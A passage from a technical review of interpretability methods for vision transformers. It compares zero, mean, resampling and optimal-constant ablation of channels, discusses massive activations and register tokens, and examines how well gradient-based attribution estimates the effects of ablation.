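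Li and Janson propose replacing the channel with the optimal constant. A constant contains no information about the current image, so it deletes as much information as any other baseline in the table. The optimal constant also causes the least total damage, because the expected loss under a random replacement is an average over the losses of many constants, and the best constant must do at least as well as that average. Any extra damage under another baseline is therefore spoofing. Li and Janson find the constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent.

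"Optimal ablation for interpretability" compared the baselines on GPT-2 small, a language model, using sentences in which the model must work out which of two people received something. Attention heads and MLP layers were removed one at a time. For the median component, the loss under the optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. By this measure, most of the loss under zero ablation came from spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads later layers, rather than from the loss of the component's information.

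Li and Janson also compared the rankings with one from a more careful replacement, which uses the value from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation with that ranking was 0.590 for zero, 0.825 for the mean, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for the optimal constant. Doing the same for photographs would require pairs of images that differ only in the relevant object, and most datasets lack such pairs.

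The result concerns whole heads and layers in one language task, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to channels in an image encoder. The optimal constant requires a separate optimisation for each channel. It also depends on the images and the loss used to fit it, so the final scores should be computed on other images.

### Massive activations: two values in CLIP

Some encoders contain large, nearly constant values, for which replacement with zero and replacement with the mean give different results. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a value above 100 that is at least roughly 1,000 times the median size in its layer. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, the largest averaged about 2,557 across texts, with a standard deviation of 141. Setting four such values to zero cut average accuracy on a set of tasks from 68.95%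 to 36.75%, while setting them to their means left it at 68.94%.

They found the same pattern in vision. CLIP is a family of models trained to match images with captions, and it can classify a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes. In CLIP ViT-L, massive activations first appear at layer 13. Sun and colleagues changed only the two largest values there, out of about 263,000 in the layer, and measured accuracy on ImageNet:

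| Two largest values at layer 13 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.5% |
| Set to zero | 59.8% |
| Set to their means | 75.5% |

The model needs the two values to be large, but they don't have to vary. Zero ablation would therefore rank their channels near the top, while mean ablation would rank them at the bottom.

This is hard to repeat with a standard mean because the massive values in CLIP ViT-L stay in fixed channels but appear in different patches from image to image. Sun and colleagues put the replacement where the massive value was, whereas an ordinary dataset mean is written into every token. If one of the 257 tokens holds a value of 200 and the others are near zero, the dataset mean is about 0.8, and writing 0.8 into every token removes the massive value almost as thoroughly as zeroing does. The mean per position has the same weakness, because the large values are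 spread over many positions. To preserve the constant, an analyst has to locate it in each image, and the ablated model then retains information about which patch held it.

Not every encoder has these massive values. Sun and colleagues found them in the large version of DINOv2 but not in the small one. They found none in a masked autoencoder, a ViT trained to fill in hidden patches, but one of its channels (number 927) was large in all tokens. An ordinary dataset mean is an adequate replacement for a channel like that. In the giant DINOv2 with registers, the massive values were always in the third register, so a mean taken separately at each position preserves them.

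### Why such values arise

Recent explanations of these very large activations come mostly from language models. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them through the Llama and Qwen families. In one or two early blocks, the MLP greatly amplifies a few channels of any token whose vector points in a particular direction. The large values stay in the residual stream until a late block cancels them by adding values of opposite sign. Until then, normalisation divides each affected token by a very large number, which pushes its ordinary channels towards zero. The affected tokens therefore become nearly identical inputs to the next attention layer, and some heads attend to them by default.

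The group then trained language models with 7 billion parameters from scratch to see which parts of the design caused massive activations. With the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818. Adding a normalisation step at the end of each block reduced it to 520 and slightly improved the model's text prediction. When they instead replaced the MLP with the GELU type found in most vision transformers, the largest activation was still 3,369. They conclude that massive activations are largely a by-product of where the design puts normalisation.

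Vemula (2026) disagrees in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*. Vemula gave small language models a second residual stream, reserved for the final answer, on the theory that massive activations exist because one stream has to hold both intermediate work and the answer. The models formed massive activations in the new stream anyway. These were smaller than usual but more concentrated on the first token, which Vemula takes as a sign that they serve a purpose.

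*Which the Eye Fears*, by Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), reports that in four language models, the matrices that compute queries, values and MLP hidden units had unusually small weights on the massive channels. The weights for attention keys were closer to normal, and later blocks kept adding to the massive channels. If vision encoders are similar, zeroing a massive channel would do most of its damage indirectly, through the attention keys and the LayerNorm divisor that all channels share. The channel would then score high even though later layers take little from it directly.

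Massive activations may also protect a model against small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, zeroed the four largest activations in a ViT-Tiny. Accuracy fell from 71.88% to 59.38%, and the share of predictions that survived an attack fell from 39.84% to 21.88%. Zeroing four random activations left accuracy at 71.72% and the share of surviving predictions at 38.75%. The four largest activations therefore matter more than the four random ones, but the drops don't show whether the model depends on their variation or only on their size.

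### The register study

The most thorough comparison of replacement values in vision transformers concerns register tokens. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) tested DINOv2 and DINOv3, each with four registers. They replaced all four registers after every block and measured the last block's features on several tasks. These included classification into 1,000 ImageNet classes, using a linear probe on [CLS], and segmentation, where a linear probe labels each patch with the kind of object it shows.

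They used four replacements. The first was zero. The second was the mean for each layer, computed from 5,000 images. The third was random noise with the same mean and variance. The fourth, shuffling, gave each image the registers of another image in the same batch, with a new shuffle at each layer. The results for the small models (ViT-S) were:

| Registers | DINOv3 classification | DINOv3 segmentation | DINOv3 patch similarity | DINOv2 classification | DINOv2 segmentation | DINOv2 patch similarity |
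|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62.0% | 78.5% | 1.000 | 67.3% | 71.3% | 1.000 |
| Zero | 25.4% | 47.6% | 0.584 | 48.4% | 61.7% | 0.605 |
| Mean | 62.1% | 78.6% | 0.999 | 67.0% | 71.6% | 0.959 |
| Noise | 62.0% | 78.6% | 0.998 | 67.0% | 71.5% | 0.955 |
| Shuffled | 62.0% | 78.6% | 0.998 | 67.8% | 71.2% | 0.952 |

The registers of an unrelated photograph work as well in DINOv3 as the right ones, although zeroing alone makes the registers look indispensable because it lowers classification accuracy by 36.6 points. The model evidently needs something register-like in those positions, but for these tasks the content can be the same for every image. A third task, matching patches between two views of a scene, showed the same pattern. DINOv3's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 57.8% with zeros and stayed at 78.6% or above with the other replacements.

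The similarity columns help check whether the mean, noise and shuffled values differed enough from the originals to count as real replacements. They give the cosine similarity between each patch's final vector with and without the replacement, where 1 means the same direction. In DINOv2 the similarity drops to about 0.95, so the replacements did change the patches, with little harm to task performance. In DINOv3 it stays at 0.998 or above. Parodi and colleagues count this as a genuine change too, but it is very small, so the DINOv2 result is better evidence that the values were really replaced.

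They also measured how much each replacement changed the attention weights, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. In the last layer of DINOv3, it was 0.177 after zeroing and 0.001 after mean replacement. In DINOv2, the figures were 0.144 and 0.005. The divergence starts at zero in the first layer and grows with depth, as one would expect if each layer adds to the distortion in its input.

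In one control, zeroing four random patch tokens instead of the registers lowered the small models' classification accuracy by at most about one percentage point, so zero vectors aren't destructive everywhere. In another, replacing [CLS] with its mean reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the same as zeroing it and equal to chance with 1,000 classes. Parodi and colleagues conclude that the content of [CLS] is specific to the image, unlike that of the registers. The second control confirms that mean replacement removes information, but its outcome was close to inevitable because the probe takes only [CLS] as input and gives the same answer for every image if [CLS] is always the same.

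The findings held in the larger ViT-B models. Zeroing the registers of DINOv3 cut classification accuracy from 73.3% to 36.8%, while the other three replacements gave 73.4%. Sun and colleagues had similarly found in 2024 that fixing all registers of DINOv2 at their means changed ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.2 points in four model sizes.

The study removes whole tokens, so applying its finding to single channels is an inference. Zeroing four registers in a ViT-S sets 1,536 numbers to zero after every block, which also erases anything later blocks write to those registers. Removing one channel at one depth changes only one number in each token. The finding is most likely to carry over to channels with a large, steady value, and least likely to matter for channels that stay near zero.

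### Evidence from single channels

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) examines MLP channels in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an open version of CLIP with no registers. In one block, fewer than ten channels were consistently very active on a few background patches and seemed to drive those patches' unusually large vectors. Zeroing ten such channels, selected from the early blocks, reduced ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. Jiang and colleagues then added an empty token to the input, copied each channel's highest activation to that token, and zeroed the channel on every other token. Accuracy stayed at 71.3%, the same as in the original model.

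A zero-ablation ranking would therefore put these units near the top because they carry a large signal that has to exist somewhere, though it doesn't have to be in any particular patch. A reader might mistake them for detectors of an important visual feature. The experiment doesn't show that the signal can be the same for every image, since the copied activation came from the image being processed.

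The replacement value seems to matter much less for ordinary attention channels. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama removed random coordinates of the attention heads' outputs in a ViT-B/16 and measured accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images. They replaced each channel with zero, its mean or its most common value, which they call peak ablation. Peak ablation avoids using the mean of a channel with two peaks, which can be a value the channel rarely takes. With half of the channels removed, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 48.7% with zero, 48.7% with the mean and 47.7% with the peak. These differences are well within the variation between random selections of channels.

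Replacement values from another input did worse, at 39.3%, but that input consisted of random pixels, so the result is weak evidence about resampling from real photographs. Pochinkov and colleagues attribute the agreement between zero, mean and peak replacement to the distribution of the values. In a language model whose channels they plotted, most channels had values roughly symmetric around zero, and a minority were centred elsewhere. That minority would barely affect an average over random channels, but those channels are the most likely to be misplaced in a ranking.

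*Outliers by Design*, a student research abstract by Mihovch, reports that the means of MLP channels before GELU differed by as much as 97 units within a single block of a ViT-B/16. With means that far apart, zero is a typical value for some channels and an extreme one for others.

A channel with a large constant value isn't always important, however. The 7-billion-parameter version of *DINOv3* develops channels with high values in all patches and all images. Penalising them during training made the model worse, but removing them from the finished model made no significant difference. The model's final LayerNorm had learned to scale them down strongly. An analyst can't tell from the size of a channel's values alone whether zeroing it will do damage, and has to test it.

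### When zero is the right choice

Replacing a channel with zero requires no reference images or random draws, so two laboratories that score the same model on the same images should get the same result. Zero also matches what happens when pruning deletes an MLP channel, so someone who plans to delete channels without changing anything else should use it for scoring. If deletion pushes later layers off-distribution, the same thing will happen in the pruned network, so the score should include that effect.

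Pruning can replace a channel with its mean instead of zero. Suppose an MLP channel has mean $m$ over the dataset, and the second matrix of the MLP multiplies it by the weight vector $w_k$. Deleting the channel and adding $m\,w_k$ to the output bias gives the same result as dataset-mean ablation and adds no computation at inference. The same method works for a coordinate of an attention head's output. It doesn't work for a residual channel, because LayerNorm uses the channel's value to compute its mean and standard deviation. The right baseline for pruning therefore depends on whether the method corrects the biases.

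Replacing a channel with its mean has the opposite fault to replacing it with zero, because it hides constants the model needs. CLIP's two massive values seem to do nothing when they are set to their means, but deleting them lowers accuracy by 15.7 points. A compression tool that relied on scores from mean replacement without correcting for the mean would remove these values first. Resampling and the optimal constant also hide such values, because both can put back a number close to the original.

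Zero ablation misses the contribution a channel makes by being inactive. Suppose an MLP channel responds to wheels, and a classifier labels a photograph "sledge" partly because that channel is at zero. Zero ablation leaves the channel unchanged, so its importance score for that image is exactly zero. Mean ablation adds a small amount of "wheel" activation and may lower the classifier's score for "sledge".

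### A rule for choosing and reporting

The replacement value should depend on the purpose of the ranking. Zero suits deletion without bias correction. The mean per position suits finding which channels carry information about the image to a readout. It should be computed separately for [CLS] and each register, using reference images from the same source as the test images. If a channel's activations have two peaks or are usually silent, its score should be checked by substituting values from other images and averaging the score over several draws. The optimal constant is worth the extra work for a short list of top channels, where a claim about a particular channel depends on its score.

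Before ablating any channel, the analyst can compute each channel's mean, standard deviation and largest value in one pass over the reference images. If a channel's mean is many times its standard deviation, replacing the channel with zero is likely to give a different result from replacing it with the mean. A largest value hundreds of times the median suggests a massive activation. The analyst should then check which tokens hold it, because an ordinary mean may not preserve it.

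A published ranking should include scores from replacing each channel with zero and with at least one baseline that keeps typical values, such as the channel's mean or its values from other images. Parodi and colleagues also recommend shuffling or mean replacement as a standard complement to zeroing. The report should state the rank correlation between the two rankings and name the channels whose ranks change most. A channel that scores high on both probably carries information that the output depends on. One that scores high with zero but low with the mean is probably supplying a constant, and it would be a mistake to describe it as a detector of a visual feature. The report should also state which images were used to compute the mean, whether it was computed separately for each position, and whether the replacement came before or after LayerNorm or GELU.

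## Scoring channels with gradients, and when the result matches removal

A gradient score estimates the effect of removing a channel without actually removing it, and one backward pass gives the estimates for all channels. If everything after the channel is linear, the estimate equals the ablation score. Real encoders are not linear, so the estimate has an error whose size depends on where the channel sits, which output the analyst measures, and how far the baseline is from the channel's actual value.

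### From the derivative to an estimate of removal

Let $h_{t,k}$ be the value of channel $k$ at token $t$ for one image, and let $f$ be the output. Saliency is the absolute derivative, $|\partial f/\partial h_{t,k}|$, and summing it over tokens gives one score per channel. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of 13 ways to explain image classifiers, applies the same formula to pixels.

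Saliency measures how sensitive the output is to a channel, whether or not the channel ever changes. It also depends on the channel's units. Measuring a channel in units ten times smaller makes its values ten times larger and cuts its saliency to a tenth, even though the network computes the same output. Multiplying the derivative by a difference in the channel's value removes this dependence on units.

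The right multiplier comes from a Taylor expansion. If $r_{t,k}$ is the baseline, the output after replacing channel $k$ in every token is

$$f(r) = f(h) + \sum_t \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{t,k}}\,(r_{t,k}-h_{t,k}) + \text{higher-order terms}.$$

Dropping the higher-order terms and rearranging gives

$$f(h) - f(r) \approx \sum_t (h_{t,k}-r_{t,k})\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{t,k}}.$$

The left side is the ablation score, and the right side is the derivative times (activation minus baseline). When the baseline is zero, the right side becomes gradient times activation, which Molchanov and colleagues derived this way for feature maps in convolutional networks. They ignored the remainder, which depends on the second derivative and the square of the activation, largely because calculating it takes so much computation.

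The same formula estimates mean ablation when the baseline is the channel's mean, and is called attribution patching when the baseline is the channel's value on another input. For photographs, that input can be an edited copy of the same picture. Žukowska et al. (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, cut the object out of an image and fill the gap by inpainting. They then run a vision transformer on the edited image and restore the original image's activations along chosen connections. They make these replacements directly instead of estimating their effects, but their image pairs would suit a gradient estimate equally well.

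Because the formula is linear in the baseline, the signed estimate for resampling, averaged over many randomly chosen replacement images, is the same as the estimate for mean ablation. Any real difference between the two kinds of ablation comes from terms that the estimate leaves out.

### Integrated gradients and neuron conductance

Integrated gradients replace the single derivative with an average along a straight path from the baseline to the actual values. For one token,

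$$\mathrm{IG}_k = (h_k-r_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_k}\bigl(r+\alpha(h-r)\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

In practice an analyst approximates the integral by averaging the derivative at perhaps ten to fifty points.

The integrated-gradients score depends on which channels move along the path. If only channel $k$ moves, the integral equals the ablation score exactly, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. But each channel then needs its own path, which takes more computation than ablating it. The usual version moves all channels together along one path, and the scores add up to the total change in the output between the baseline and the image. Individual scores may then differ from ablation scores. Suppose the output is $h_1 h_2$ and both channels equal 1. Setting either one to zero removes the whole output, so each has an ablation score of 1. Moving both from zero together gives each a score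 of 0.5, because the method divides their joint effect between them. Gradient times activation gives each a score of 1, the same as ablation.

*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* uses a joint path, scaling a set of neurons from different layers from zero to full activation at the same time, to measure the set's combined contribution. Its scores shouldn't be taken as estimates of the effect of removing each neuron alone.

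Neuron conductance moves the image instead of the channels. The path fades from a baseline image $x'$, such as a black square, to the real image $x$, and the score adds up the derivative times the change in the channel at each step:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_k = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{dh_k}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha,$$

with both derivatives taken at the image $x'+\alpha(x-x')$. All the activations along this path come from an actual input, though a half-faded photograph is an odd one. A straight path inside the encoder may pass through combinations of channel values that no image produces. The drawback of conductance is that the analyst can't choose the channel's baseline, which is whatever value the channel takes on the black image.

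### A linear example

When the output is a weighted sum of channels plus a constant, $f = \sum_k w_k h_k + c$, the derivative with respect to $h_k$ is $w_k$ everywhere, so the derivative times (activation minus baseline) exactly equals the ablation score. Integrated gradients give the same number. Conductance gives $w_k$ times the difference between the channel's values on the input and baseline images, which equals the ablation score when ablation sets the channel to its value on the baseline image. Linear readouts are common. For example, a linear probe on an encoder's final features is linear if the analyst measures the raw score rather than the probability.

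Even here the choice of score can reverse the ranking. Take a readout with three channels,

$$y = 0.1a + 2b + c,$$

where $a$ is always 50, $b$ is +1 or −1, and $c$ is 2.5 or 3.5. All combinations are equally likely. Averaging absolute scores over images gives:

| Score | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | b, c, a |
| Gradient times activation | 5 | 2 | 3 | a, c, b |
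| Zero ablation | 5 | 2 | 3 | a, c, b |
| Gradient times (activation minus mean) | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | b, c, a |
| Mean ablation | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | b, c, a |
| Drop in correlation with the original $y$ after zeroing | 0 | 0.76 | 0.03 | b, c, a |

Each gradient estimate matches its ablation exactly, so the choice of baseline affects both rankings in the same way. The constant channel $a$ ranks first with a zero baseline and last with a mean baseline, and $c$ ranks above $b$ with the zero baseline only because most of $c$'s value is a constant 3.

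The last row follows from the variances. Channel $b$ contributes a variance of 4 to $y$, and channel $c$ contributes 0.25. Setting $b$ to zero lowers the correlation with the original output to $\sqrt{0.25/4.25} = 0.24$, while setting $c$ to zero lowers it only to $\sqrt{4/4.25} = 0.97$. Setting $a$ to zero shifts every output by the same amount, so the correlation stays at 1.

The two importance scores in DReX, the model of image complexity, may therefore disagree. Skaza and colleagues use the score in the second row and one similar to the score in the last row. The scores in those two rows rank the channels in opposite orders here, even though the gradient estimate is exact. A disagreement between the two DReX rankings would thus be weak evidence that its gradients are inaccurate.

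Removing a channel that mostly adds error can raise DReX's correlation with human ratings, even though the channel's gradient score may be large. Gradient times activation is also an inexact estimate of the effect of zeroing a channel, because the trained part of DReX contains LayerNorm, GELU and a softmax. Comparing this estimate with the mean absolute change in predicted complexity after zeroing would test the estimate alone. Alternatively, since $r$ is a smooth function of the 2,880 predictions, differentiating $r$ itself would give a first-order estimate of each $\Delta r_j$.

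### Saturation

A derivative describes only what happens close to the current value. If the output is $\min(h, 1)$ and the channel's value $h$ is 2, a small change in $h$ doesn't change the output, so the derivative and gradient times activation are both 0. Setting $h$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the ablation score is 1. Integrated gradients average the derivative along the path from 0 to 2 and multiply it by the distance. The derivative is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is also 1.

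Class probabilities saturate in the same way. Suppose a two-class classifier's logit for "dog" is 7 higher than its logit for the other class, and the whole margin comes from one channel. The probability of "dog" is 0.999, and removing the channel lowers it to 0.5. But the derivative of the probability with respect to the margin is only 0.0009, so the gradient estimate of the drop is 0.006 instead of 0.499. This underestimate gets worse as the classifier becomes more confident. Measuring the logit margin instead of the probability avoids the problem.

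Saturation also happens inside the encoder. GELU is nearly flat for strongly negative inputs, so an inactive MLP unit has almost no gradient at its input, even if the baseline input would activate it. Scoring the unit after GELU helps because the next operation is a matrix multiplication, which is linear. Attention weights saturate too. When a head gives nearly all its weight to one token, small changes to its queries or keys hardly alter the weights, but replacing a whole query may shift its attention to a different token.

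### LayerNorm makes the scores sum to zero

Suppose the output depends on a token only through a final LayerNorm. Multiplying all of the token's channels by the same positive number $c$ multiplies their mean and standard deviation by $c$ as well, so LayerNorm's output stays the same. (This ignores epsilon, a tiny constant that implementations add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero.) Since the output doesn't change with $c$, its derivative with respect to $c$ is zero. At $c = 1$ the chain rule gives

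$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = 0.$$

The terms of this sum are the gradient-times-activation scores of the token's channels. They add up to zero whatever the token contains, so a token can't have positive scores without negative ones. If a readout averages the patch tokens after this LayerNorm, adding up the scores in each patch gives an image map that is zero everywhere.

The token (10, 1, −1, 2) from the previous section shows how this affects single channels. Let the output be the first channel's value after LayerNorm, which is 1.67.

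| Channel | Value | Gradient times activation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0.120 | 2.121 |
| Second | 1 | −0.012 | −0.004 |
| Third | −1 | −0.036 | −0.031 |
| Fourth | 2 | −0.072 | −0.036 |

The estimate for the first channel is about 18 times too small. The gradient measures the effect of slightly lowering the channel's value, which also lowers the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by, so the two changes nearly cancel. They no longer cancel when the value is lowered to zero, because a different channel then dominates the token. With a mean of 9.5 as the baseline, the estimate is 0.0060 and the true effect is 0.0065. Before a LayerNorm, gradient times activation is least reliable for large values, such as massive activations, with a baseline of zero.

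The identity is exact only where the token reaches the output solely through the LayerNorm. At an earlier block, the residual stream also carries the token around the LayerNorm, so doubling the token makes it larger relative to what later blocks add. The scores there needn't sum to zero, though each later LayerNorm still distorts them.

One remedy is to treat LayerNorm's divisor as a constant when computing the derivative. Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, recommended this. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, thought it likely to help for whole residual-stream vectors but did not test it there. For the token above, it raises the first channel's estimate under zero ablation from 0.12 to 1.79, much nearer the true 2.12. But with the mean as the baseline, the estimate is 0.09, about 14 times too large. Holding the divisor constant makes sense for a big change that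 leaves the token's overall size about the same, but it is a poor default for small changes to one dominant channel.

LayerNorm isn't the only source of error and may not be the main one. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares attribution patching with exact patching in the language model GPT-2 Small and in a version fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate in the residual stream before each block, where its estimates are known to be poor.

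### KL divergence has no first derivative

Some removal scores, including the one Yu and Wu use for pruning, measure the KL divergence between the intact and ablated outputs. The gradient estimate of such a score is zero for every channel, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has been removed, and first derivatives are zero at a minimum. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point this out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* and therefore use other output measures. The gradient estimate is also zero for the correlation between a model's ablated and intact predictions, which is at its maximum of 1 before anything is removed.

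The first term that isn't zero is of second order. If $q$ is the intact distribution over classes, $p$ is the distribution after removal and $\Delta z_c$ is the change in the logit of class $c$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{c\sim q}(\Delta z_c), \qquad \Delta z_c \approx (r_k-h_k)\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h_k}.$$

The variance is over classes, weighted by their intact probabilities. It is zero when all logits shift equally, as it should be. In the earlier example with dog and wolf logits, removing channels A, B and C gave divergences of 0, 0.07 and 0.41. The second-order formula gives 0, 0.05 and 0.25, so it ranks the channels correctly but underestimates the divergences for B and C.

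Computing this directly for 1,000 classes takes 1,000 backward passes per image. A shortcut is to draw a class at random from $q$, differentiate the log probability of that class, multiply by the distance to the baseline and square the result. Half the average of these squares converges to the same number over many draws. The averaged squared derivative is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how strongly a distribution responds to a parameter.

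Training loss causes a similar but milder problem. Molchanov and colleagues note that the average derivative of the loss goes to zero as training converges, so signed scores averaged over the training set carry little information. Scores on individual images still vary, and the model depends on channels with large positive and negative scores. Molchanov and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of each image's score before averaging.

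### How closely the estimates match in convolutional networks

Pruning researchers were the first to measure how well gradient scores agree with removal for individual channels. In 2016 Molchanov and colleagues compared their gradient score with the effect of removing each feature map in VGG-16 and AlexNet. Within a layer, the average rank correlation was between 0.58 and 0.81, depending on the network and dataset. It also varied a good deal by depth. In VGG-16 fine-tuned on bird photographs, it was 0.95 in the first layer and 0.54 in the eighth.

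Across all layers at once, the correlation was only 0.02 to 0.37. Dividing each layer's scores by their L2 norm raised it to between 0.55 and 0.78. Part of the mismatch may arise because the score averages over the positions in a feature map, whereas the Taylor formula sums over them, and layers differ in their number of positions. To compare channels from different blocks of a vision transformer, an analyst should sum over tokens and then check the scale of each block's scores against a few real ablations.

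Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) got much better agreement in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*. They squared the estimated change in loss and compared it with the effect of zeroing each filter in three networks trained on ImageNet. Across all layers, the rank correlation was 0.965 for ResNet-101, 0.999 for VGG-11 and 0.932 for DenseNet-201. The averages within layers were lower, at 0.870, 0.974 and 0.849, because it is easier to tell an important layer from an unimportant one than to rank the channels within a layer.

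Where the channels were scored mattered more than the formula. For the first convolution of each residual block in a smaller ResNet, scoring channels after batch normalisation gave a correlation of 0.955, while scoring them before it gave 0.275. Batch normalisation rescales each channel using its mean and variance over a batch of images. The correlation was probably lower before normalisation because this rescaling undoes small changes in a channel's scale during training, much as LayerNorm undoes a change in the scale of a whole token. Adding the second-order term helped far less, raising the correlation from 0.955 to 0.968 after normalisation and from 0.275 to 0.376 before it.

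These networks have no attention and no LayerNorm, so the high figures may not hold for vision transformers. An MLP unit scored after GELU is the closest equivalent of the favourable case, while a residual channel scored before a LayerNorm resembles the unfavourable one.

### Attribution patching in language models

Most tests of gradient estimates in transformers use language models. Syed and colleagues scored edges, the connections through which one attention head or MLP feeds another. In a small language model that completes Python documentation, they compared the estimates with exact patching and found an $R^2$ of 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they interpreted to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. For the edges with the most extreme estimates, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off as they gradually moved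 the original activation towards its replacement, so the initial gradient was misleading.

Despite this, the method recovered circuits (small subnetworks that carry out one task) better overall than an earlier method based on exact patching, although the earlier method did better on one of three tasks. The comparison used circuits that people had found by hand as the reference. A rough estimate can evidently separate important edges from unimportant ones even when it gives poor values for their effects.

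Kramár and colleagues tested queries, keys, values and head outputs, as well as single MLP neurons, in the Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They looked for false negatives, which are components with a large real effect but a small estimated one. Saturated attention caused many of them, especially among queries and keys. They address this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after that. For all queries and keys together, this adds less computation than two forward passes.

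Other false negatives came from cancellation. A component can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the true total is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which is ten times too small. Kramár and colleagues recompute the gradient several times, each time blocking it at a different layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one backward pass per layer. They call the method with both changes AtP\*.

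Cancellation usually depended on the pair of inputs, so the second change helped less when they averaged over many pairs. For single neurons scored over a whole dataset, they recommend plain attribution patching. This is encouraging for ranking MLP channels in an image encoder over a dataset. But they judged each method by how quickly it leads to the most important components, assuming that exact patching follows, and didn't measure how close the estimated effects are to the real ones.

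*RelP* (2025) replaces the ordinary derivatives in the backward pass with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing an output score back through the layers. It reports closer agreement with exact patching in language models.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion. For a single value, the corrected estimate of the ablation score is

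$$f(h)-f(r) \approx f'(h)\,(h-r) - \tfrac{1}{2}f''(h)\,(h-r)^2.$$

When a component consists of many numbers, the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, replaces $f''$. A second backward pass gives the product of the Hessian and the change in activation without computing the full matrix.

The experiments covered attention heads in language models from five families with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, MLP neurons before the activation function in some of them, and whole MLP outputs in one. The main measure is the average error on the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. In the table, "IOI" is the task of working out which of two people received something, and "greater-than" is a task about comparing numbers. The five-step version applies the correction at five points along the path from the original activation to the replacement.

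| Model and task | First-order estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The correction works well where the error is moderate. In Pythia-410M on the IOI task, the change in activation was too large for a single step, which overshot and doubled the error. Even five steps barely helped on factual recall. A single step also cannot fix true saturation, because the second derivative is zero there too, as in the $\min(h,1)$ example at $h = 2$.

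Zhang and Wang find that most of the error arises in the layers after the component. When they corrected for the curvature of the MLP neuron's own activation function, the error rose above 750%. That curvature had almost no correlation with the curvature of the whole network ($r = 0.04$). The full correction reduced the error by 56% to 67% for neurons scored before the activation function, but by only 2% to 7% for neurons scored after it. They attribute the smaller reduction to the latter case being nearly linear already. Kramár and colleagues also score neurons after the activation function for this reason, and the same choice is sensible for the MLP channels of a vision transformer.

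A high ratio of the second-order term to the first-order estimate is a sign that the estimate may be inaccurate. In Pythia-410M, 40% of the components had a ratio above 0.3. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components above the threshold had errors that large. One attention head in GPT-2, with a ratio of 1.32, ranked 7th by actual effect but 27th by the first-order estimate. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

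One backward pass gives the first-order estimates for all channels, but correcting the estimates for single channels takes a separate second-order pass for each. An exact ablation takes one forward pass from the channel onwards, which is no more work, so an analyst with a list of doubtful channels may as well ablate them.

### Agreement varies by model

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching in two models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instruction, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and exchanged activations between the original and altered runs. The correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero.

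Altered directions caused much of the mismatch between estimated and real effects in π0.5. In several layers the estimate was close to zero while the real effect was strongly negative. Leaving out those cases raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251, which is still weak. Because the estimates were worst in early layers, Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the later ones.

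The test covered the outputs of whole attention layers in the action expert, the part of the model that generates movements, but not single channels or the vision encoder. Replacing a whole layer's output is a much bigger change than replacing one channel, so a linear estimate of its effect should be less accurate. Still, both action experts are transformers trained with the same kind of objective, so the result is a reason not to assume that an estimate validated on one model will work on another.

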